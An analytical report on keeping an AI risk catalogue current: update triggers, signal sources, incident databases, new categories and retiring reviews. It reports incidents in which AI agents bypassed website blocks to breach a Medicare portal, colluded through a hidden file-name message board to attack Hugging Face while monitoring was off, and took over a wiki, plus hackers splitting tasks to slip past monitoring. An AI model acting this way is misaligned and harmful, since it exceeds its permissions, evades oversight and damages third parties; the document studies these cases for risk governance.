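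Three triggers for updating an AI risk catalogue seem promising: a model crosses a capability threshold, a serious incident fits no category, or the residual class grows. The residual class, or "other", holds the cases that fit no category. Events in 2026 suggest that all three triggers need careful wording.

A capability threshold could trigger updates, but test scores change too quickly to be a good basis for one. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. A trigger set at every ten points would have gone off three times that year, and it would stop working as scores approached 100%. A trigger set at each doubling of METR's time horizon would go off every 3.6 months at the latest rate, much like a fixed schedule.

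A better threshold might be a decision by a government or developer to restrict a model because of what it can do. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of national security concerns about their cyber capabilities. That request would have met the threshold and could have led to a reassessment of AI-assisted cyberattacks in an evidence report. The Repository would not have needed a new category, because it already has subdomains for cyberattacks and for dangerous capabilities.

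The same trigger would have gone off again when OpenAI, also at the government's request, limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" before releasing it publicly on 9 July. That restriction was meant to allow time for testing, so by itself it was weak evidence of danger. Maintainers could avoid duplicate work by combining triggers that concern the same risk and occur within, say, three months of each other. This trigger also depends on politics, since a government that never restricts models would never set it off.

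In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had communicated and collaborated beforehand. The attack was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, but it would not have met the condition for an update. The MIT AI Risk Initiative already defines subdomains for AI systems that act against human goals, for dangerous capabilities such as cyber-offence, and for multi-agent risks including collusion. The attack fits all three, so a coder would have assigned it to one of them and taken no further action.

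The condition should therefore be broader. Any serious incident could start a check within two weeks, in which two people categorize it separately. If they choose different categories, or if the best category would mislead users about who was harmed and how, the maintainers should consider a category change. For the July attack, "pre-deployment" would be misleading because the victim was an outside company. The Repository's team could start from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker, which already sorts reported incidents by risk domain.

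**A growing residual class.** The Repository's domains have no "other" class, so this trigger cannot work for them, however badly new risks fit. Its Causal Taxonomy has an "Other" class for each variable, but the 2026 paper defines "Other" under Entity more broadly, so that class could grow and cause a false alarm even if the risks themselves had not changed. Maintainers should compare counts only when the definition has stayed the same, or recode a sample of old entries under the new one.

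The number of risks flagged during coding would be a simple substitute for the missing class. When the Repository's coder finds a risk unclear or hard to classify, the coder flags it and the team discusses where it should go. Every flagged risk ends up in a category, but the number of flags would still be a good early sign of problems with the categories. The team would only have to record the flags and publish the count with each release.

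### Frequent updates and noise

One objection to frequent updates is that they amplify noise, because a maintainer who reacts to every new result will sometimes react to errors, flukes and publicity. Even medicine has no agreed statistical solution to this problem. Cumpston and Flemyng say that Cochrane discourages the use of sequential methods, which correct for repeated tests, in updated meta-analyses, except within a planned series of studies.

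A catalogue that only lists risks involves no such tests, but its triggers can go off by chance, especially when batches are small. Suppose that the Repository's coder normally flags 2% of new risks as hard to classify, and that the team reviews its categories whenever the share is at least twice that. In a batch of 200 risks, a review would require at least eight flags, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If the team checked monthly batches of 20, a single flag would be enough, and about a third of months would produce a false alarm.

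The team could still check every month if it counted flags over the last 200 risks instead of the last 20. The objection applies much more to changing the catalogue often than to searching for evidence often. Monthly searches do no harm if most lead only to a status note.

Different changes also need different amounts of evidence. Adding an entry is easy to undo, so one credible source may be enough. A change to a risk rating should usually wait for a second source to confirm it, unless the possible harm is severe and a temporary warning would cause little disruption. Category changes need the most evidence, because users have to adapt again if the maintainers reverse them. In the model above, a category added by mistake and later removed would cost users 60, not counting the effects of any decisions they had based on it, which is far more than a false alarm that leads only to a meeting.

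## Finding signals of new risks

An update trigger is useful only if maintainers hear about new risks in time. They depend on signals, which are early, unconfirmed information that suggests a new or changed risk. A signal may turn out to be a mistake, a hoax or a risk the catalogue already covers. The main sources of signals are developers' disclosures, user reports, news-based incident databases, published research and surveys of experts.

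### Developers' disclosures

Developers can learn of a new risk before anyone else because they hold the logs of what their models do, including models they have not released. Outsiders hear about it only if the developer notices the problem and decides to report it, and both steps can take a long time.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into medical spending. When websites blocked its requests, it got around the blocks and read files that were not public. The dates in the table come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages presented to parliament.

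| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI records the breach internally, after a review of billions of agent runs | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
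| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it | 97 |

The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government about the Medicare breach. But more than half of the 97 days may have passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, and a legal deadline for disclosure cannot shorten that period. If somebody had noticed the breach in June, it could have served as a warning before other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

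In another case, Fortune (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the incident similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases. But a company that reports only new kinds of misbehaviour hides how often the known kinds happen.

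OpenAI has since begun to publish more. On 16 September it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) adds that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

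The law requires developers to report only some incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare the main rules in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The EU's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting a "serious incident", which must involve actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's definition of a reportable incident also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer before any harm occurs, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach would probably meet neither definition, since investigators had found no harm to any individual.

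Disclosures are also a poor basis for comparing companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* used a language model to search public documents for cases in which AI agents misbehaved, and found 24 with enough detail to use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This split probably reflects which company publishes such details more than whose models behave worst.

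Smaller developers disclose very little about risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents that developers post with their models on Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others.

### User reports

Some harms appear only when people use a system, and automated monitoring misses many of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

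Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms in posts on Reddit, a large collection of online forums. The team, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, collected 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 posts about AI harms and summarised each one. It then built a set of categories in three stages, without seeing any existing taxonomy:

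1. It extracted short concepts from the summaries, such as "API token leaks". This gave 1.6 million concepts.
2. It merged similar concepts in batches of 200, over repeated rounds, until about 43,000 were left.
3. It took the 20,000 concepts that appeared in the most posts and arranged them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

The computing for the whole project cost about $3,500, so the maintainers of a catalogue could afford to repeat it regularly.

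To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts that it had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. Precision was 0.70, so about 30% of the accepted posts were not about AI harms. Recall was 0.97, but this is too high for the full dataset, because accepted posts made up half of the sample but only a tenth of the 5.7 million posts. The published figures imply that one of the 50 rejected posts described a harm. If 2% of all 5.2 million rejected posts did too, the filter missed about 104,000 posts describing harms and kept about 402,000, which gives a recall of about 0.80. This estimate rests on a single post, so the true figure could easily be much lower or higher.

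Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They judged that theirs covered 13 fully, eight partly and three not at all: power centralisation, environmental harm, and AI welfare and rights. They counted the subdomain on cyberattacks and weapons as partly covered because none of the Reddit categories mentioned weapons. Some people posted about the missing subjects, but too rarely to produce a category. Over 70% of the posts described harm to the person writing, so the method is best at finding harms that people can recognise in their own lives. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and more educated than the general population.

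The method also found harms not named in the Repository's subdomains, including unfair pay algorithms for gig workers, extra work caused by adopting AI too early, and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. About 8,500 posts were about this grief, with peaks in August 2025, when OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. A coder could file this grief under overreliance in the Repository, so it is a signal of a possible new risk, and whether to give it its own category is a separate decision.

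Rowe and colleagues argue that this approach cuts the time needed to detect a harm "from months to days", but they did not measure this. They built their categories afterwards, from all 18 months of posts, and looked back to see when each harm had increased. Someone watching Reddit in August 2025 would not have had these categories yet. The team also did not compare its dates with when other sources first reported the same harms. Other people had clearly noticed companion grief. OpenAI briefly restored GPT-4o because of the backlash, and users of the companion app Replika had mourned a change to their chatbots in February 2023, which De Freitas and colleagues studied in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024).

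The choice of forums may also exaggerate recent growth. The team used the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026. A forum where complaints had recently increased was therefore more likely to be included than one where they had died down a year earlier.

A fair test would be to build the categories from posts up to a certain date, note which new harms appeared, check how long the incident databases took to record them, and count false alarms. Rowe and colleagues have already done part of this by running their process on 12 months of data as well as on all 18.

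Anyone who uses the method to look for new risks should change its third stage. That stage discards more than half of the merged concepts because few people mentioned them, so it could miss new harms, which are rare at first. Maintainers could read a sample of the discarded concepts each month.

### How drug regulators detect signals

The number of posts about a harm does not show whether the harm is unusually common with a particular kind of system. Drug regulators face the same problem when doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects. They rarely know how many people took a drug without trouble, so they compare reports about different drugs. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is the share of reports about one drug that mention a certain reaction, divided by the same share for all other drugs.

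Here is an invented example for AI:

| | Reports that mention the harm | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other AI systems | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The harm appears in 30 of the 200 reports about companion chatbots (15%) and in 20 of the 1,000 other reports (2%), so it is 7.5 times as common in the companion chatbot reports.

Evans, Waller and Davis set out the usual thresholds in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). A signal needs at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level. The example meets all three thresholds, with a chi-squared value of about 70.

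When Evans, Waller and Davis applied these thresholds to 15 new drugs in Britain, they found 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably symptoms of the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation. Maintainers of an AI catalogue should also expect most signals to concern risks they already list.

A high ratio does not show that the system causes the harm. Lonely people may be more likely to choose a companion chatbot, for instance, and would report more distress whatever the chatbot did. News coverage can also prompt many similar reports, and one person may post the same complaint in several forums.

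The ratio does not show how often the harm happens either, because it leaves out everyone who reported nothing. Suppose 30 million people use companion chatbots and 2 million use the other systems. There would then be one report of the harm per million users of companion chatbots and ten per million users of the other systems, even though the ratio is 7.5.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a signal. If an outage led to 1,000 extra complaints about companion chatbots, the harm would appear in 30 of 1,200 reports and the ratio would fall to 1.25. This could easily happen with Reddit posts, since Rowe and colleagues' model labelled 45% of them as general user frustration. Maintainers should remove complaints about outages and prices before calculating the ratio.

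Checking many combinations also produces false alarms. With 47 harms and 20 systems there are 940 ratios, and about 43 would pass the chi-squared test by chance, although the other two conditions would remove many of these. Finally, a harm can't be counted until someone has named it. Rowe and colleagues' method can suggest names for new harms, and the ratio can then show which systems to investigate first.

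### News-based incident databases

Three public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. Sidhu and colleagues compare their definitions and methods:

| Database | What it includes | How it finds cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Submissions from the public |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events in which AI leads to actual harm; it labels credible risks of harm separately, as hazards | Automated monitoring of news outlets |
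| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm | Submissions from the public, among other sources |

The OECD monitor contains over 17,000 incidents and the AI Incident Database over 1,600 reports, according to Rowe and colleagues. The totals differ partly because the two collect cases in different ways. Databases also have no agreed way to count a fault that recurs or affects many people, so a rising total may not mean that harm is becoming more common.

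These databases can list an incident soon after a newspaper reports it, but any delay in reporting also delays the entry. None of them could have learned of the Medicare breach from the news before late September. Their entries are easier to check than anonymous posts because each links to published reports, though several newspapers may be repeating the same unconfirmed claim.

Hazard entries in the OECD's monitor are especially useful for finding new risks. OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) covers a July 2025 warning by OpenAI's chief executive that the company's new ChatGPT Agent might be tricked into disclosing private data. It is classed as a hazard because no harm had happened yet. A year later, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classed another agent problem as an incident because users had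 lost data. Anyone who downloads only the incidents would miss the hazards. Software writes the monitor's explanations for these labels, so maintainers should read the original article before relying on one.

News reports favour some harms over others. Rao and colleagues compared what developers mention in model cards, what researchers list in the MIT AI Risk Repository and what the AI Incident Database had recorded by January 2025:

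| Share of entries | Model cards | MIT Repository | Incident database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Fraud and manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Scams are easy to report because they have a victim, a date and often a sum of money. Rao and colleagues think systemic harms such as rising inequality rarely reach the news because they lack these details. They therefore see researchers' interest in systemic harms as foresight, but the experts' neglect of fraud as a blind spot. This interpretation is reasonable, but the percentages can't prove it because they show only how often each harm is mentioned, regardless of how serious it is. The data also predate the agent incidents of 2026.

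### Published research and expert surveys

Published research usually arrives later than news, but it can explain how a harm comes about and detect gradual changes that nobody would report as an incident. It is biased towards older models and measurable harms. Maintainers looking for signals should also read papers about a single new danger, even if their catalogue's admission rules exclude such papers, as the MIT AI Risk Repository's rules do.

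Researchers can also survey experts, a method called expert elicitation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has asked experts which AI risks will cause the most severe harm, who is most vulnerable and who is responsible for acting. It collected separate judgements for a business-as-usual future and for one with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks.

Expert surveys take time to organise, but they can cover harms that have not happened yet. They are probably better for deciding which signals to investigate than for finding new ones, because experts who rate a fixed list cannot add to it. Asking the experts what the list leaves out would help. Agreement among experts can also be misleading if they have all read the same papers.

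### Risks that cause no early incidents

Some risks, such as an attack with a biological weapon developed with AI's help, may cause no recorded incidents until the harm is severe. If such an attack had a 2% chance of happening each year, there would be a 90% chance of no attack in five years, so the absence of attacks would be weak evidence of safety. Other harms, such as the concentration of power, build up without any single event for a journalist to report. A harm can also stay hidden because the victims do not know that AI was involved, or because a model conceals what it is doing.

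Near misses can warn of some disasters. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI. For risks without near misses, maintainers need methods that do not depend on past events.

In horizon scanning, a team regularly searches for early signs of change in places such as preprints, patents and product announcements. Experts then choose the developments that seem most important and least known. Conservation scientists have done this every year for more than a decade. Their first list, in Sutherland and colleagues' *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, had 15 items, including microplastic pollution, which later became a major public concern. Successes like this are easy to remember, but a fair assessment would also count the items that came to nothing and the problems the list missed.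 Maintainers of an AI risk catalogue could use horizon scanning to produce a watch list, which they would keep separate from the confirmed entries.

Threat modelling starts from a possible harm and works out the steps that would lead to it. For example, to establish itself on somebody else's servers, an AI agent might have to get past a block, break in, read internal files, write files and keep its access. In the Medicare breach, the agent did the first four. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence of ongoing access. The breach apparently did little direct damage, but it was a serious signal because the agent completed so many of these steps.

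Developers and independent evaluators can use capability tests to check whether a model can carry out the steps in a threat model, ideally before its release. This can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed, although testers find only what they think to look for, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Capability tests also don't show what a model will do in ordinary use. In the Medicare case, a hacking test could have shown that the agent was able to break into a website, but not that it would do so to finish a routine research task.

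## Deciding whether a signal needs a new category

Most confirmed signals fit an existing category. When one doesn't, maintainers have to decide whether to broaden an existing category or create a new one. A new category makes much more work for users than a new entry does, so a single case that doesn't fit is rarely enough reason to add one.

### From unplaced cases to categories

Maintainers can work in four steps:

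1. Compare the case with the definitions of the existing categories and file it under the one that fits.
2. If none fits, put the case in the residual class and note what was wrong with the nearest category.
3. When the residual class holds several cases, group those that share a cause or a kind of harm.
4. For each group, widen an existing definition, add a subcategory or add a top-level category.

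The notes from the second step help with the fourth. If every case in a group failed to fit the same category for the same reason, that category probably just needs a wider definition.

The MIT AI Risk Repository team made all three kinds of change while adapting DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy, according to the appendix in which Slattery and colleagues describe their drafts:

| Change | When it suits | Example from the drafts |
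|---|---|---|
| Wider definition | The risk is familiar but the wording is too narrow | Definitions written for text from language models came to cover decisions and actions by other AI systems |
| New subcategory | The cases fit a broad category but none of its subcategories | Competitive dynamics and governance failure, under socioeconomic and environmental harm |
| New top-level category | The cases fit no broad category | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

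One draft also had a subcategory for lethal autonomous weapons, which the team later merged into the one on cyberattacks and weapons. The change didn't affect users because the taxonomy was not yet public. Maintainers of a published catalogue can also avoid disrupting users by testing a new category privately on a batch of cases.

### A trial on workplace agents

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used much the same procedure in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* to classify the risks of AI agents at work. They took descriptions of 2,078 computer-based job tasks from a US government database and asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, for up to five ways an agent could cause harm in each, which produced 8,356 scenarios. They added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study that deliberately provoked AI agents into misbehaving.

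They then tried to fit all 8,589 cases into an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks, which had 12 categories and 48 subcategories. GPT-4o mini matched the generated scenarios, and people matched the real cases. The team looked for recurring themes in the cases that didn't fit. They made each theme a subcategory if it belonged within an existing category, and a new category if it didn't. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories but only 44 subcategories, so the team must also have merged, promoted or dropped some old subcategories.

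The category of geopolitical and security risks came entirely from real incidents, and none of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under it. Ordinary job tasks may rarely lead a model to generate geopolitical scenarios. People may also have been more likely than the model to label a case as unmatched. La Malfa and colleagues wonder whether truly novel risks are harder to find with a language model. Workers who read a sample of the scenarios rated their originality at 2.96 out of 5, and a second language model, which rated all of them, gave 1.80.

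Whether a signal needs a new category depends heavily on how strictly a coder judges fit. La Malfa and colleagues do not say in their main text how many scenarios were unmatched, so it is hard to tell how badly the old taxonomy had failed.

A later part of the study suggests that a residual class can also miss problems. The team asked 26 workers to classify five risks each under three taxonomies, including the Repository's. Workers could answer "no good fit", but they found a category at least 96% of the time under each taxonomy. Under the Repository's, 52% of their answers went to a single domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations". A family doctor commented on a case in which an AI system prescribed the wrong drug, saying that the Repository emphasised the technical failure over the danger to patients.

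A broad category can therefore fill up with poorly matched cases while the residual class stays almost empty. Some crowding was inevitable here because the test cases were all about agents at work. But the same domain held only 26% of the risks in version 3 of the Repository, so maintainers could treat a jump of that size as a reason to check whether the cases in the category belong there.

### What a count of new labels measures

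Researchers can also group cases without a starting taxonomy, as Rowe and colleagues did with Reddit posts. The number of apparently new types then depends heavily on how they group the cases.

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to find mentions of AI risk in the annual reports of British listed companies and sort them into ten fixed categories. To check whether any category was missing, they asked a model to label 100 of the mentions in its own words. It successfully labelled 96, producing 107 different labels. Many were rewordings of each other, such as "AI fraud exposure" and "GenAI fraud risk". The researchers merged the labels by hand into eight themes. Six matched fixed categories, and the researchers judged the other two, data governance and model ethics, to be close to existing ones.

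The 107 labels show that wording varied, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the risks were new. Jaworski and Sutton reasonably concluded that their categories omitted no major theme in the sample, but the sample was small enough to miss rare risks. A risk that appears in 1% of mentions has a 38% chance of being absent from a sample of 96 mentions.

The merging may also have hidden some categories of risk. Four of the ten fixed categories never emerged as themes, including operational and technical failure, which the fixed classifier had found in more than half of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI risk. The free labels had probably spread such failures among other themes. If merging can hide a category that common, it can easily hide a new risk.

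*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines how people and organisations respond to AI incidents, and seems at first to have found much that is new. The researchers started with an MIT taxonomy of 23 kinds of mitigation, drawn from 13 published frameworks. A language model extracted the responses described in 6,893 news texts and drafted categories for them in batches. The researchers compared these drafts with the MIT taxonomy and added nine subcategories, seven of them in four new categories. Of the 23,994 labels the model then assigned, 9,629 (40%) went to the new subcategories.

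But the new subcategories cover responses such as lawsuits, fines, compensation, product withdrawals and denials of responsibility, all much older than AI. Published frameworks mostly advise organisations on preventing harm, while journalists report what happens after it occurs. The 40% therefore mainly reflects the difference between these two kinds of source. It also depends on what counts as mitigation, since denying responsibility protects a company from liability but doesn't reduce harm.

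Popchanovska and colleagues describe their result as a 67% expansion, which matches the number of labels in new subcategories divided by the 14,365 labels in old ones. The number of subcategories grew by 39%, from 23 to 32.

### Estimating how many types are still unseen

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. Maintainers could apply two of the ecologists' estimators to AI incidents. Suppose that maintainers have sorted 500 incidents into 40 types, of which 10 have occurred once and 5 twice.

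The Good-Turing estimator gives the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen type. It divides the number of types seen once by the number of incidents:

10 / 500 = 2%

Ten of the 500 incidents are the only ones of their type, so each would have looked new when compared with the other 499. This suggests that the next incident has about a 2% chance of being an unseen type. At that rate, the chance of at least one unseen type in the next 50 incidents is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%.

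The Chao1 estimator gives a minimum for the number of unseen types. With *f*₁ types seen once and *f*₂ seen twice, it is:

*f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10

The catalogue would then have at least 50 types in total, including the 40 already seen. The formula assumes that each type occurs at its own steady rate. If a type has an expected count of *λ*, the chances of seeing it zero, one and two times are *e*^(−*λ*), *λe*^(−*λ*) and *λ*²*e*^(−*λ*)/2. Adding these up over all types and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality shows that the expected number of unseen types is at least the square of the expected *f*₁ divided by twice the expected *f*₂. This minimum is exact only if every type is equally common, and the expected number is higher when some types are much rarer than others.

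Both estimators rely on a fixed set of types, each with a constant chance of occurring. This may be roughly true of a forest over one summer, but new technology can create types that were previously impossible. Suppose a new kind of agent comes into use, and 5% of incidents now belong to a type that could not have happened before. The chance that the next incident is of an unseen type is then 5% plus 2% of the remaining 95%, or 6.9%. The estimate from the old data is still 2%, and collecting more data from before the change would not correct it.

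The Good-Turing estimate also depends on how finely coders sort the incidents. If every incident had its own label, all 500 types would occur once and the estimate would be 100%. With only seven broad domains, probably no type would occur just once, and the estimate would be zero.

The estimators are still useful as a baseline. If the 2% estimate is right, about two of the next 100 incidents should be of types not seen before. Seven or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so that many would suggest that the technology has begun to produce new types of incident, or that the coders have started to split cases more finely.

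### Are AI agents a new kind of risk?

There is a good case for filing agent incidents under existing categories. An agent that reads private files compromises privacy, and an attacker who hides instructions for an agent in a web page exploits a security vulnerability. A separate category for agents would need to repeat most of the others, and would grow to hold most of the catalogue as more AI products became agents.

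The argument for a new category is strongest when several agents interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) describes three ways groups of agents fail: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It also describes seven risk factors, including network effects and selection pressures. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, calls these risks "distinct from those posed by single agents" in *New Report*. Campbell (2026) reaches a similar view in *Moltbook, Agent Collectives, and the AI Risk Matrix*, based on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

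Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, explains that a group of agents may lack the safety properties of its members. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had divided an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and given them to separate Claude agents. The company's monitoring failed to recognise the tasks as parts of an attack.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is less clear evidence for a separate category. The agents used file names in a compromised internal system as a hidden message board, shared ways to break in, and cited their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. But Anderson notes that they probably wouldn't have found the board if they hadn't already been looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these tests, so ordinary safeguards for single agents might have stopped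 the attack. Hammond's report and Anderson's article both come from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which specialises in this subject, so they are not independent support for one.

The MIT team added its multi-agent subdomain in April 2025. The law firm Burges Salmon says in *MIT living AI Risk Repository* that the addition reflected recent research on complex agent interactions. Slattery and colleagues mention one newly added paper on the subject, Hammond's, and their definition closely follows it. Their appendix gives reasons for earlier changes to the domains but has no entry for this one. The new subdomain contained 3% of the risks in version 3 and appeared in 5% of the documents, or about three of the 65.

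The evidence was thin, but the decision looks good in hindsight. The subdomain was in place seven months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign and 15 months before the attack on Hugging Face. A team that waited for serious incidents would have added it much later.

Maintainers can classify a case involving AI agents by asking whether the risk would remain if there were only one agent. If it would, they can file the case under privacy or security and record in a separate field that the system was an agent. Users can then count agent incidents without any change to the categories. If the risk depends on how agents interact, it belongs in the multi-agent subdomain.

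### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

Some cases would be hard to categorize. Suppose two AI companies, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Suppose they then announced this without naming the algorithms, revealing their methods or reporting any attacks.

"Cyberattack" is the obvious category, but the Repository's definitions point elsewhere:

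| Subdomain | Fit |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Poor. It covers people who use AI to develop or use weapons, and the companies reported no attack |
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Poor. It covers flaws in AI systems and in the software tools and hardware behind them, while these flaws are in cryptography that everyone uses |
| Dangerous capabilities | Best. It covers abilities, including cyber-offence, that increase an AI system's potential to cause mass harm |

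The last of these fits only partly, because it treats the AI system as the source of danger. A company can restrict or delete a dangerous model, but the weaknesses would still exist, and anyone who learned the method might be able to exploit them without the model. The main remedy would be to replace the vulnerable cryptography.

The best first response would be to widen the definition of dangerous capabilities to include harmful knowledge a model produces. A new subcategory would be premature, since the companies would have published too little for anyone to define its boundaries. Maintainers could put the case on a watch list and reconsider if someone uses the method in an attack, or if AI finds comparable flaws in other systems that everyone relies on.

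### Four criteria for admission

A new category should meet all four of these criteria. The numbers are judgements that maintainers could adjust:

- **Distinct cause:** the harm comes about in a way that no existing definition describes.
- **Distinct remedy:** people would need to do something different to prevent or repair it.
- **Enough cases or severity:** there are at least five independent cases, or one credible case that could lead to severe harm.
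- **Reliable coding:** two people working separately choose mostly the same cases for the category.

The first two keep out categories that only describe a new setting. The third allows for rare disasters. The two examples above would do as follows:

| Criterion | Multi-agent risks | Weaknesses in cryptography (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct cause | Yes: interaction between agents | Partly: the danger can outlast the model |
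| Distinct remedy | Yes: monitoring whole groups and the channels between agents | Yes: replacing the cryptography |
| Enough cases or severity | Yes: several serious incidents | Possibly severe, but few details are public |
| Reliable coding | Not yet shown | Not yet shown |

The Repository cannot currently meet the fourth criterion, because only one person codes each risk. A test need not be large, but maintainers should measure agreement carefully, because two coders can agree on most cases overall while often disagreeing about which ones belong in the new category. Suppose two people code the same 100 cases and each puts 12 in the new category, with eight in common. They agree on 92 of the 100 cases, but on only eight of the 16 that at least one of them put in the new category.

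That overlap is the better measure, and two thirds would be a sensible minimum. On a similar measure, Jaworski and Sutton's model and their single human annotator averaged only 0.33 across the ten risk categories, partly because the model added valid labels that the annotator had missed. If two coders fall short, maintainers can rewrite the definition and try again on a fresh batch. They can list a severe risk under the nearest category before the coders agree, and move it later.

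## Retiring reviews and categories

Maintainers can stop updating the evidence on a risk without withdrawing the category it belongs to. Withdrawing a category needs stronger reasons because, like other category changes, it affects users' old records.

### When to stop updating a review

In *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, Murad, Wang and colleagues (2023) give four reasons to take a review out of living mode:

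- The evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that people need to make decisions.
- The question matters less to patients, clinicians, policymakers and researchers.
- Nobody expects new studies on the topic.
- The team no longer has the resources to continue.

They would judge whether evidence is conclusive by its GRADE certainty rating, which takes more into account than statistical tests do. Their worked example is a review of drugs meant to stop kidney cancer returning after treatment. *Adjuvant Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors in Renal Cell Carcinoma* (2021) explains that its authors planned to keep the review living until the main outcomes reached a high level of certainty. They then published a last update with "concluded" in its title.

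When a review is retired, its authors should tell readers why in a dated notice. A review that closed because the evidence was conclusive is probably still safe to use, but one that closed because the money ran out may be wrong within months. In *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) therefore ask review authors to publish a retirement plan or say that they have none.

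A plan for retiring a review can be as simple as an end date. According to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, the medical journal *BMJ* gives living reviews two years, after which editors and authors decide whether to continue. Many COVID-19 reviews lapsed without notice because nobody had to make that decision. A fixed term would suit AI risk catalogues too, because it would require someone to decide whether to continue them.

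### Cochrane's "stable" reviews

From 2006 to 2019, Cochrane could label a review "stable", meaning its authors had stopped updating it but expected it to stay relevant for years. Bastian and Hemkens (2019), in *Enough evidence and other endings*, found 507 stable reviews, or 6.6% of the 7,645 that Cochrane had not withdrawn. Most were not living reviews, but the reasons for the label correspond fairly well to the four triggers. The table covers the 505 reviews that gave a reason.

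| Trigger | Closest reasons given for "stable" status | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive evidence | Firm conclusions that new studies are unlikely to change | 39 (7.7%) |
| Question matters less | Treatment superseded, withdrawn or not in general use | 60 (11.9%) |
| No new studies expected | Little, no or infrequent research expected | 331 (65.5%) |
| No resources | Low priority, or authors unavailable | 21 (4.2%) |
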